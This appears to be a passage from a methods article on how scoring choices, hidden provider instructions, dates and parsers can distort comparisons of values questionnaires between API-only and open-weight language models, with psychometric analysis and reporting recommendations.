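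An instruction about formatting can change the recorded answer even if the model's choice stays the same. For example, a regex that misses bold letters would extract answers correctly from GPT-5's plain replies but miss answers from an open-weight model that often uses Markdown. A year later, the same regex could favour the open-weight model, because OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as tending to use lists, tables and Markdown.

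Developers have reported problems from such changes. *The stupid decision to remove markdowns from the GPT-5 API's JSON response* describes a program that turned Markdown replies into formatted pages and stopped working properly with GPT-5 models. The complaint is about how replies looked, however, and the developer did not count misread choices. The large parser errors that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues measured came from open-weight models. An effect on recorded choices is therefore plausible, but these cases do not show how large it would be for an API-only model.

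Instructions about length and tone could change how often a model hedges. In the February 2026 forum thread, a user posted text they attributed to OpenAI's system message for GPT-5.2. It includes instructions to be concise and direct, avoid stock openings such as "Great question", and start with the answer. OpenAI has not confirmed this wording. If the text is accurate, it would discourage the kind of preamble that made Llama2-Chat's first token a poor guide to its written answer, but only in the API-only model.

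The invented figures below illustrate how this could change a score. They show 100 replies from one model to the earlier item on honesty (A) and kindness (B), under two system prompts.

| System prompt | Chooses A | Chooses B | Hedges | A's share of the choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction about style | 50 | 20 | 30 | 71% |
| "Be concise and start with the answer" | 55 | 35 | 10 | 61% |

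With the style instruction, 20 replies that had hedged choose an answer instead, 15 of them kindness (B) and 5 honesty (A). Honesty's share of the choices falls by 10 points, even though no reply switched from honesty to kindness. If only the API-only model received this instruction, readers might mistake the drop for a difference in the models' values.

There is evidence that system prompts can have large effects on other kinds of task. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports that shorter system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of the company's internal coding tests, but warns that results will vary. In *ProactBench*, Harfi, Salimi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act on needs that users imply but don't state. When they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the scoring criteria as a system instruction, human raters preferred the new reply in 80% of the 144 comparisons without a tie.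 That instruction told the model exactly what a good reply required, so a general request for brevity would probably have a weaker effect.

Neither result involves a choice between fixed options. For opinion items, the closest evidence comes from experiments in which Röttger et al. and Shen et al. wrote their own visible instructions. Those instructions affected both hedging and choice, but the experiments do not measure the effect of a provider's hidden instructions on either.

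The date could affect answers by revealing that the model is in a test. Andon Labs was concerned because models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Its examples show that GPT-5 mini noticed the conflict and began to question other details. The examples do not compare the model's decisions with and without the real date, so they cannot show whether its choices changed.

This risk seems small for a one-line item about honesty and kindness, because it mentions no date that could conflict with the real one, and a model could easily recognise it as a test question anyway. The risk is greater for long scenarios with invented dates, such as a moral dilemma that unfolds over several weeks.

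A date can also change what a question means. Suppose a model is given a 2020 survey question about whether the president is handling the economy well. With only the question, it may answer about the president most prominent in its training data, but if it is also told that the year is 2026, it may answer about the current president. A stated knowledge cutoff could lead to non-answers. In the GPT-5.4 case, the model reportedly declined to "state reliably" anything after June 2024, so it might refuse a question about a later policy even if its training data covered that policy.

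### What changes between runs?

If a provider adds the current date to its hidden instructions, the model's input changes every day even when the researcher sends the same request. A fixed version name doesn't prevent this. GPT-5 mini's reply in February 2026 came from a version labelled 7 August 2025, so the date can change many times under one version name. If a batch runs past midnight UTC, the same model could receive two different dates.

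Providers also update the models themselves. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI changed the response style of GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API to give fewer overly long or bullet-heavy replies. Such an update could change a parser's error rate and the share of hedged answers. In its announcement, OpenAI did not specify whether the new style came from further training, a new system prompt or both.

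One name can cover two versions at the same time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a document on its August updates, explains that ChatGPT received a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol while Codex, the company's coding tool, kept the July version. OpenAI distinguishes the versions by month, so a paper that reports only "GPT-5.6 Sol" wouldn't show which one it tested.

### Partial controls

A researcher can give the open-weight models the same text that an API-only model is known or believed to receive. This is easy for the date. For the reported text on style, it is better to run each open-weight model with and without it. If a model answers without reasoning, the researcher can compare the two sets of option probabilities with no sampling error. A shift from 60% to 52% for honesty would show that this kind of instruction can matter. No shift would suggest that the text has little effect on those open-weight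 models, but GPT-6 Astra might still respond to it differently.

Copying a provider's hidden instructions into an open-weight model's prompt doesn't reproduce their priority. OpenAI's hidden message ranks above the researcher's instructions, while many open-weight models have only one system prompt for both. The gpt-oss format has separate system and developer messages, so it allows a closer imitation.

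Researchers can also replace hidden defaults with explicit ones by giving every model the same instructions on length and format. According to the reported GPT-5 text, the model should follow such requests, and OpenAI's documented verbosity setting also controls length. Instructions about dates are less dependable, as GPT-5 mini and Luna showed, so it is safer to avoid simulated dates where possible. It is also safer to leave out tools that the items do not need. Explicit instructions may affect the answers too, but readers can see them and every model receives the same ones.

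Good records make later changes easier to find. Harfi and colleagues compared 16 API-only and open-weight models and published each model's identifier and access date. A values study could add the full text of each open-weight model's template, every API setting and the number of input tokens. If the token count for an unchanged request rises by 200, the provider has probably added text, although the text can also change without changing the count.

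Repeating a study helps separate random variation from changes over time. Harfi and colleagues sampled each model once and checked the stability of the rankings with three independent runs of two models. To look for changes by the provider, a researcher should spread the runs over several weeks and include an open-weight model with a fixed template and date. If the API-only model's answers shift while the open-weight model's stay the same, the provider is the likely cause.

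Such a check needs enough replies to distinguish a real change from noise. With 100 replies in each run and a share near 50%, the standard error of the change is about 7 percentage points, so a 6-point shift could easily be noise. With 1,000 replies in each run, the standard error falls to about 2.2 points. Even a stable result cannot rule out hidden instructions, because instructions that are the same in every request affect every run the same way.

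## How can a scoring effect be told apart from a real difference between model families?

An open-weight control can reveal that a provider changed something between runs. It can't show whether two model families differ in their values or only in how a study scored them. For that, a researcher needs a model of what goes into a recorded answer. Psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, has a simple one that needs only one extra term:

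log(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b + γ

P is the probability that the study records the keyed option, the one that counts towards the trait. On the item about honesty and kindness, a study of honesty would key option A. θ is the strength of the model's trait. The item's location, b, is the trait level at which a model would choose the keyed option half the time. γ is the method effect, which can differ between items and scoring methods.

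Suppose an open-weight model and an API-only model have the same level of a trait, and a sensitive item is located at that level. A study scores the open-weight model by first token, with no method effect, so the log-odds are 0 and the choice rate is 50%. It scores the API-only model by text. On this item, the API-only model often adds caveats that prevent the parser from reading its honest answers, which gives a method effect of −1. The log-odds fall to −1 and the recorded rate falls to 27%.

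If the other items have no method effect, a differential item functioning (DIF) test matches the two groups on those items and flags this one, because API-only models seem to choose honesty 23 points less often than open-weight models with the same trait level. The test would flag the item in the same way if API-only models really did treat it differently.

### Why can't the test name the cause?

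The problem is easier to see with a real family difference on the item, δ, added to the model:

log(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b + δF + γM

F is 1 for API-only models and 0 for open-weight ones, and M is 1 for text scoring and 0 for first-token scoring. If a study scores every API-only model by text and every open-weight model by first token, F and M are equal for every model, and the last two terms merge into (δ + γ)F.

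The data can show that δ + γ is −1, but not whether the method effect is −1 and the family difference is zero, or the reverse. The family difference could even be +1, hidden by a method effect of −2. Adding models or replies makes the estimate of the sum more precise but doesn't help to split it.

One comparison in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) has this problem. The researchers gave personality and risk questionnaires to 46 open-weight and 10 proprietary models, using constrained generation to get answers from the open-weight models and a regex for the proprietary ones. They then compared the two groups on response bias, a tendency to pick one end of the scale regardless of the item's content. The proprietary models were less biased, significantly so on two of five personality traits, and the researchers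 took this as a sign that more capable models are less biased.

Scoring may have contributed to that gap. Constrained generation makes a model give a rating even when it would have written something else, while a regex only extracts a rating if the model wrote one. Among the open-weight models, which were all scored the same way, bias fell only slightly with size, and the trend was not significant on any trait. Size is a rough measure of capability, so this doesn't prove that scoring caused the gap. Applying the regex to freely generated answers from some of the open-weight models as well would have shown how much the scoring method mattered.

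### Effects on every item and effects on some

If the method effect is the same on every item, the first equation becomes (θ + γ) − b, and the effect looks like part of the trait. If it varies across items, a DIF test measures only how far each item's effect is from the average. The table shows the approximate DIF results for two groups with equal traits, if text scoring has an effect of −1 on some of 20 items and the test matches models on all 20.

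| Items with a method effect of −1 | Apparent gap in the trait | Apparent DIF on those items | Apparent DIF on the other items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.05 | −0.95 | +0.05 |
| 5 | −0.25 | −0.75 | +0.25 |
| 15 | −0.75 | −0.25 | +0.75 |
| 20 | −1.00 | 0 | No other items |

With 15 affected items, the five unaffected ones look the most distorted. Psychometricians often deal with DIF by purification, which means removing the items with the most DIF from the matching set and estimating again. This works well when most items are sound, but here it would probably remove the five unaffected items. The estimates would then wrongly show those items favouring the API-only models by a full point.

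Reverse-keyed items can expose one kind of uniform effect. On a questionnaire about anxiety, agreeing with "I worry about things" counts towards the trait, and agreeing with "I keep my cool" counts against it. Meyer and colleagues use this to split a model's ratings into two parts:

trait = midpoint + (forward average − reverse average) / 2

bias = (forward average + reverse average) / 2 − midpoint

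On a scale from 1 to 5, a model that averages 4.2 on forward items and 3.4 on reverse items has a trait score of 3.4 and a bias of 0.8. If a scoring method adds 0.3 to every rating, the averages rise to 4.5 and 3.7. The trait score stays at 3.4, but the bias rises to 1.1.

Balancing forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items protects the trait score against a scoring method that favours high numbers or a particular letter. It doesn't help when the effect depends on what the answer means. If a parser drops replies that report anxiety, the average falls on forward-keyed items and rises on reverse-keyed ones, as it would if the model reported less anxiety.

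### How do researchers estimate DIF for language models?

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, compared language versions of the same test. About 100 instruction-tuned models, each with fewer than 20 billion parameters, answered 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages and 400 exam questions in seven. The researchers looked for items that became unusually hard or easy in translation:

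1. For each language, they fitted the equation above without a method effect, which gave every item a difficulty b.
2. They chose the quarter of the items whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages. These served as anchors to put each language's difficulties on the same scale as the English ones.
3. For every other item, they calculated how far its difficulty had shifted from English.
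4. They tested whether each shift was larger than sampling error would explain, with a correction for testing many items at once.

On average, 48.3% of the tested mathematics problems and 31.8% of the exam questions shifted significantly. The mean size of these shifts was 1.14 on the log-odds scale for mathematics and 1.50 for the exam questions. Across both tests, shifts of this size change the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points when an item's difficulty matches the model's ability. The invented method effect of −1, which lowers a rate from 50% to 27%, is therefore about as large as an average translation effect.

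Every model in this study answered every language version, so differences between models can't be mistaken for differences between languages. A study of scoring could use the same design with scoring methods in place of language versions, and the analysis would be easier. Dhar and colleagues needed anchors to remove each language's overall difficulty because a model may really know less in Swahili than in English. Changing the scoring method doesn't change the model's weights, so with the same input the model has the same tendencies. The whole difference in scores is therefore an effect of the method, including any part that is equal on all items.

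Differential item functioning (DIF) between model families is harder to interpret. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) estimated it for Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi on five benchmarks. They adjusted for each model's pattern of abilities, gave every item a separate term for each family, and measured the gap between each item's highest and lowest terms. They then rescored the models on the half of the items with the smallest gaps.

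Overall rankings hardly changed, but many close comparisons reversed. On four of the five benchmarks, the selected items reversed 31% to 47% of the pairs from different families that had been within one point of each other. Random sets of items with the same length and a similar mix reversed 11% to 25%. On the fifth benchmark, the selected items reversed no more pairs than random ones.

All five of these families have open weights, so families can differ on particular items even when they have the same type of access. A DIF flag is therefore weak evidence of either a scoring problem or a difference in values. Zheng and Yang state that a large distance shows neither an unfair item nor a causal mechanism. *Rating the Raters* (2026) examines individual models, using a term for each pair of item and model that shows where a model rates text more severely than its general tendency predicts. This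 term locates a disagreement but does not identify its cause.

Small studies may not detect DIF. If 46 open-weight and 10 API-only models, the group sizes in the personality study, each give one yes-or-no answer to the sensitive item, the standard error of the difference in log-odds is about 0.8, even if the researcher knows every model's trait exactly. A study of this size would usually miss a method effect of −1.

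### What if the items don't measure one trait?

A DIF test matches models on a trait, so it assumes that the items measure one, which is often false for personality questionnaires. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a 60-item questionnaire on five traits. To get variation, they had each model answer as 100 different characters. They then fitted factor models to test whether the answers varied together as they would if each item reflected its intended trait.

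One measure of fit was the comparative fit index, where 0.95 or more counts as acceptable. With one factor per trait, GPT-4 reached 0.78 at best and Llama 2 reached 0.49. People's answers also fell short, at 0.79. Dividing each trait into three parts raised the human fit to 0.90 but made GPT-4's worse. Adding a factor for the general tendency to agree made the human fit acceptable or very close to it, but the calculation failed to reach a solution for any of the language models.

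Sühr and colleagues also considered comparing the factor model's parameters between groups, a standard test of measurement invariance. They didn't run this test because it makes sense only if the factor model fits within each group. A routine reliability check would not have revealed the problem, since Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely a questionnaire's items are related, was as high as 0.94 for Llama 2.

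The three models are old, but later work supports the same conclusion. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites a 2025 factor analysis that also failed to recover the five traits. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) describes questionnaires whose items group into factors by scoring direction rather than content.

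Response bias would produce that split. Meyer and colleagues found that it accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models on the five traits, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people. Among people, high averages on forward items went with low averages on reverse items, but among models they went with high averages on reverse items. A DIF test on such data that matched models by how often they agreed with items would pair them regardless of their personalities.

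Sühr and colleagues also used different scoring methods for different models in their 2023 study. For the GPT models, they took a one-token reply and recorded the scale's midpoint if the reply wasn't a valid answer. For Llama 2, they rescaled the probabilities of the valid answers. Recording the midpoint pulls a model's measured tendency to agree towards zero, so part of the gap between GPT-4 (0.6 points) and Llama 2 (1.5) could come from scoring. Scoring can't explain the whole gap, because GPT-3.5 was scored the same way as GPT-4 and its result was 1.5, the same as Llama 2's.

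Researchers disagree about how strictly to require measurement invariance. Under the validity workflow, a comparison between groups can't be interpreted until tests have shown invariance. *GYROval* notes that this standard is disputed in cross-cultural research. Christian Welzel, who created the index of emancipative values, rejects strict invariance, and a later analysis found that his index does not meet it across countries.

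The more relaxed view is a poor justification for mixed scoring, because the researcher chose the scoring methods and can change them. It is reasonable for surveys of people, since nobody can remove the differences between countries. Comparing a language model with itself under two scoring methods doesn't require a trait model, and it works on a single item, even one that measures nothing coherent.

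### Which designs separate the two?

The simplest solution is to score every model by its written replies. M is then 1 for every model, so the scoring method no longer differs between the groups. Researchers can also score the open-weight models both ways on every item, which shows how large the method effect is. The invented results below are for one item.

| | First-token scoring | Text scoring |
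|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | 65% | 55% |
| API-only models | Not available | 45% |

A study with mixed scoring would compare 65% for the open-weight models with 45% for the API-only models and report a gap of 20 points. Scoring the open-weight models again by text gives 55%, so 10 points of the gap come from the method and 10 remain between the groups. On the log-odds scale, the total difference of −0.82 divides into −0.42 for the method and −0.40 for the groups.

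This needs far less data than a DIF test, because each model is compared with itself. If the model answers without reasoning first, its first-token probability is exact. With 100 written replies and a choice rate near 50%, the standard error of the text score is about 0.2 in log-odds, so an effect of −1 would be obvious from a single model. When a model almost always picks the same option, log-odds become unreliable and percentage points are safer.

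Scoring open-weight models with both methods also helps in choosing anchors for a DIF test. If the two methods give almost the same results on 12 of 20 items, those 12 are better anchors than items chosen only because the model families agree on them.

*QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source tool that makes it practical to change one component of the pipeline at a time while keeping the rest fixed. The tool can give the same questionnaire to models run on the researcher's own hardware or through an API, and collect answers through token probabilities, restricted replies or free text. It can also reverse the answer options, change their labels or reword the questions.

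Benchmark designers can help by writing items that suit both methods. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday knowledge in 141 language varieties, gives each item a prompt and two or four possible solutions. Its "cloze" format uses option-string scoring, adjusted for length. In its "generation" format, the model receives the options and writes up to 2,048 tokens, and a program searches the reply for the answer. The main results use the generation format for instruction-tuned models, both open and closed. The cloze format is meant for base models, which have had no instruction tuning.

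*Global PIQA* avoids comparing open models directly with closed systems, even with a common format, following the argument of Michaelov and colleagues. Its charts show the closed systems as dashed lines, a "skyline" for the open models to reach. This caution is justified because the closed systems ran with reasoning switched on and may include components other than a language model. But the paper also reports a gap between the best open-weight model, at about 82% on the translated questions, and closed systems above 90%, and many readers will treat that as a comparison.

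With reasoning off, a researcher can score the API-only models GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna by both first token and text on the same prompt. OpenAI's Decisions API can also be compared with the text interface to Luna, but the 30-point gap between them on subjective questions is still unexplained. A new study of that gap should use identical wording, record refusals for each item, and repeat each request to Luna several times.

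### Does the effect carry over to API-only models?

Scoring all models by text removes the method effect from a comparison only if text scoring affects both groups equally:

gap in text scores = real difference + (γ for API-only models − γ for open-weight models)

If a parser reads Claude's replies well and Gemma's badly, scoring contributes to the measured difference between them, even though every model went through the same program. Similarly, an older study with mixed scoring can be corrected by subtracting an effect of −0.42 measured on open-weight models only if API-only models would have shown the same effect.

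That is doubtful, because the gap between first-token and written answers varied greatly with model size even within Llama2-Chat. *Survey Response Generation*, which compared eight ways of getting survey answers from ten open-weight models, estimates a single average effect per method for all the models. Such an average can hide opposite effects, as the paper's separate results on consistency show. Moving from first-token probabilities to a restricted choice lowered the consistency of answers across option formats from 0.34 to 0.18 in the smallest models, but raised it from 0.27 to 0.74 in the largest (1 is perfect agreement).

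Researchers can test the assumption by leaving out one open-weight family at a time. Suppose the method effect on an item is −0.3 for Qwen, −0.4 for Gemma, −0.5 for Llama and −1.2 for Mistral. With Mistral left out, the average effect is −0.4, which predicts a text score of 40% for a Mistral model that chooses the keyed option 50% of the time by first token. Its actual text score would be 23%. A correction that can be off by 17 points for an open-weight family could be off by as much for Claude, so a corrected gap of 10 points between Claude and the open-weight models would be weak evidence of a real difference.

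If the correction predicts every left-out family well, the next step is to test it on an API-only model that can be scored both ways. Testing Terra, Sol and Luna would show whether the effect in OpenAI's models falls within the range for open-weight families. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models are also useful because they come from the same developer and may share some of its training methods. Google's open-weight Gemma models could be used in a similar way for Gemini.

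None of this works for a model such as GPT-6 Astra, which returns no log-probabilities. A researcher can only estimate the method effect for Astra from similar models and give a range. If the effect across all the models tested runs from −0.2 to −0.6, the range for Astra's corrected result should be at least that wide.

Parsing errors are easier to check than the method effect as a whole, because a sample of written replies from each family is enough.

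### Which common method works best?

*Survey Response Generation* gives the broadest comparison of candidates, with 32 million simulated answers. The models played real survey respondents, described by traits such as age and party, and the researchers checked the answers against what those people had said. Three of the eight methods use token probabilities, so they are unavailable or limited with API-only models. The other five need only text:

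- **Restricted choice:** the model fills in one field of a JSON reply, and the software allows only valid options there.
- **Restricted reasoning:** the same, but the model first writes its reasoning in another field.
- **Verbalised distribution:** the model writes a probability for every option in a JSON reply.
- **Open-ended classification:** the model answers freely, then the same model assigns its reply to an option.
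- **Open-ended distribution:** the model answers freely, then writes probabilities for the options based on its reply.

The next table compares all eight. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and rewards correct predictions of every option, including rare ones. The changes are relative to plain first-token probabilities. Consistency is the agreement between a model's answers when the options appear as full text or letters, in the original or reversed order. The consistency figures cover models with 32 to 70 billion parameters.

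| Method | Change in F1, German vote choice 2017 | Change in F1, US social attitudes 2021 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | Reference | Reference | 0.27 |
| First token, valid options only | +0.051 | −0.032 | 0.53 |
| First token after "My answer is" | +0.069 | −0.021 | 0.32 |
| Restricted choice | +0.242 | +0.015 (not significant) | 0.74 |
| Restricted reasoning | +0.219 | +0.052 | 0.69 |
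| Verbalised distribution | +0.233 | +0.011 (not significant) | 0.60 |
| Open-ended classification | +0.215 | +0.037 | 0.76 |
| Open-ended distribution | +0.212 | +0.018 | 0.69 |

The researchers advise against token probabilities and suggest trying the restricted methods first. That advice is for simulating people and applies only partly to measuring a model's own values, because a questionnaire about those values has no human answers for the model to match. A method could also predict German voters better because the model does the task more carefully in that format, which would be little evidence of its own opinions. The choice of method made much less difference on the American attitude questions, which most resemble a values questionnaire.

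Restricted choice and open-ended classification are almost equally consistent, which matters for both purposes. Restricted choice is much cheaper, but it forces an answer, so the valid options should include one for declining, worded the same way for every model. Open-ended classification shows refusals and hedges in the model's own words. In a comparison of families, one classifier should read all the replies, instead of each model classifying its own.

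Restricted choice and the restricted first-token method both limit the model to valid options, but their consistency was 0.74 and 0.53, respectively. The main visible differences are that restricted choice puts JSON text around the answer and uses the model's written choice instead of a first-token probability. Two providers that enforce JSON in different ways might therefore get different answers from the same model. Running an open-weight model locally and through a hosting company, with the same list of options, would test this.

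The questions also need to be presented the same way to both groups of models, which was not the case in System1-Arena. Kreutner and colleagues gave models 16 questions on how warmly survey respondents felt towards various groups, on a scale from 0 to 100, and asked the questions either together or separately. They measured the distance between the distribution of the models' answers and that of real people's answers, so a smaller distance is better. Asking all the questions together reduced the distance from 14.7 to 13.6 for Llama 3.3 70B and from 27.5 to 18.2 for Llama 3.2 1B, but increased it from 16.4 to 17.6 for Gemma 3 4B. Presenting the questions differently to each group of models therefore adds another effect that depends on the model.

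### What does text scoring for everyone cost?

Giving up exact probabilities reduces precision, but less than it might seem. Suppose a study collects 100 replies from one open-weight model and 100 from one API-only model, and each chooses an option about half the time. The standard error of the gap is 7.1 percentage points. Using an exact probability for the open-weight model lowers it only to 5.0, because the API-only model's score is still an estimate. Collecting 400 replies from each model lowers it to 3.5 without scoring the two models differently. Researchers can still use the open-weight probabilities in a separate analysis of those models, where they help with studying rare options and measuring uncertainty.

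Computing time is a more serious concern for long replies. *Survey Response Generation* reports that open-ended methods and reasoning models need orders of magnitude more processor time than token probabilities or restricted choice. But a values questionnaire is small compared with that study. With 50 items, two option orders, 20 models and 50 replies per item in each order, it needs 100,000 replies. The study's main experiments produced about 32 million answers in 614 hours on two H100 processors, or roughly 50,000 an hour. At that rate, the questionnaire would take about two hours, or longer if most of the replies were free text. Collecting text adds no work for the API-only models, because the questionnaire study has to do it anyway.

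Asking several questions at once saves more time. With Llama 3.3 70B, Kreutner and colleagues needed about 1.6 hours to ask all 16 questions together and 3.4 hours to ask them separately. But earlier answers can influence later ones, which is a risk for values research. The researchers recommend asking questions together by default when the prompt includes a long description of a person, but only after testing the effect on the model being used. When values items are short and the prompt has no such description, asking them separately seems worth the extra time.

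Text scoring also leaves out most base models, which tend to continue a questionnaire instead of answering it. This is a problem for researchers who want to know whether instruction tuning changed a model's values. They only need to compare two versions of one open-weight model, so they can score both by probability and leave out the API-only models. If base models have to appear in the same report as Claude or GPT, they belong in a separate table. Scoring the tuned open-weight models both ways then lets readers relate the two tables, although it can't show how a base model would have scored by text.

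### What should a study report?

- The scoring method for each model, with the full prompt, the chat template where it is readable, and the settings for reasoning and temperature.
- The number of replies per item, the option orders, and whether the model saw the items separately or together.
- The gap between families when every model is scored by text, as the main result.
- Both scores for each open-weight model on every item, and the total probability on the answer options before rescaling.
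- The method effect for each open-weight family separately, and for any API-only model that returns probabilities.
- Refusals, other non-answers and extraction failures for each family and item, with the range of results that they allow.
- The parser's error rate on a sample of replies from each family, as judged by people.
- For any DIF or invariance test, the anchor items, the reason for choosing them, and how well the trait model fitted within each group.
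- The raw replies, so that others can score them again.
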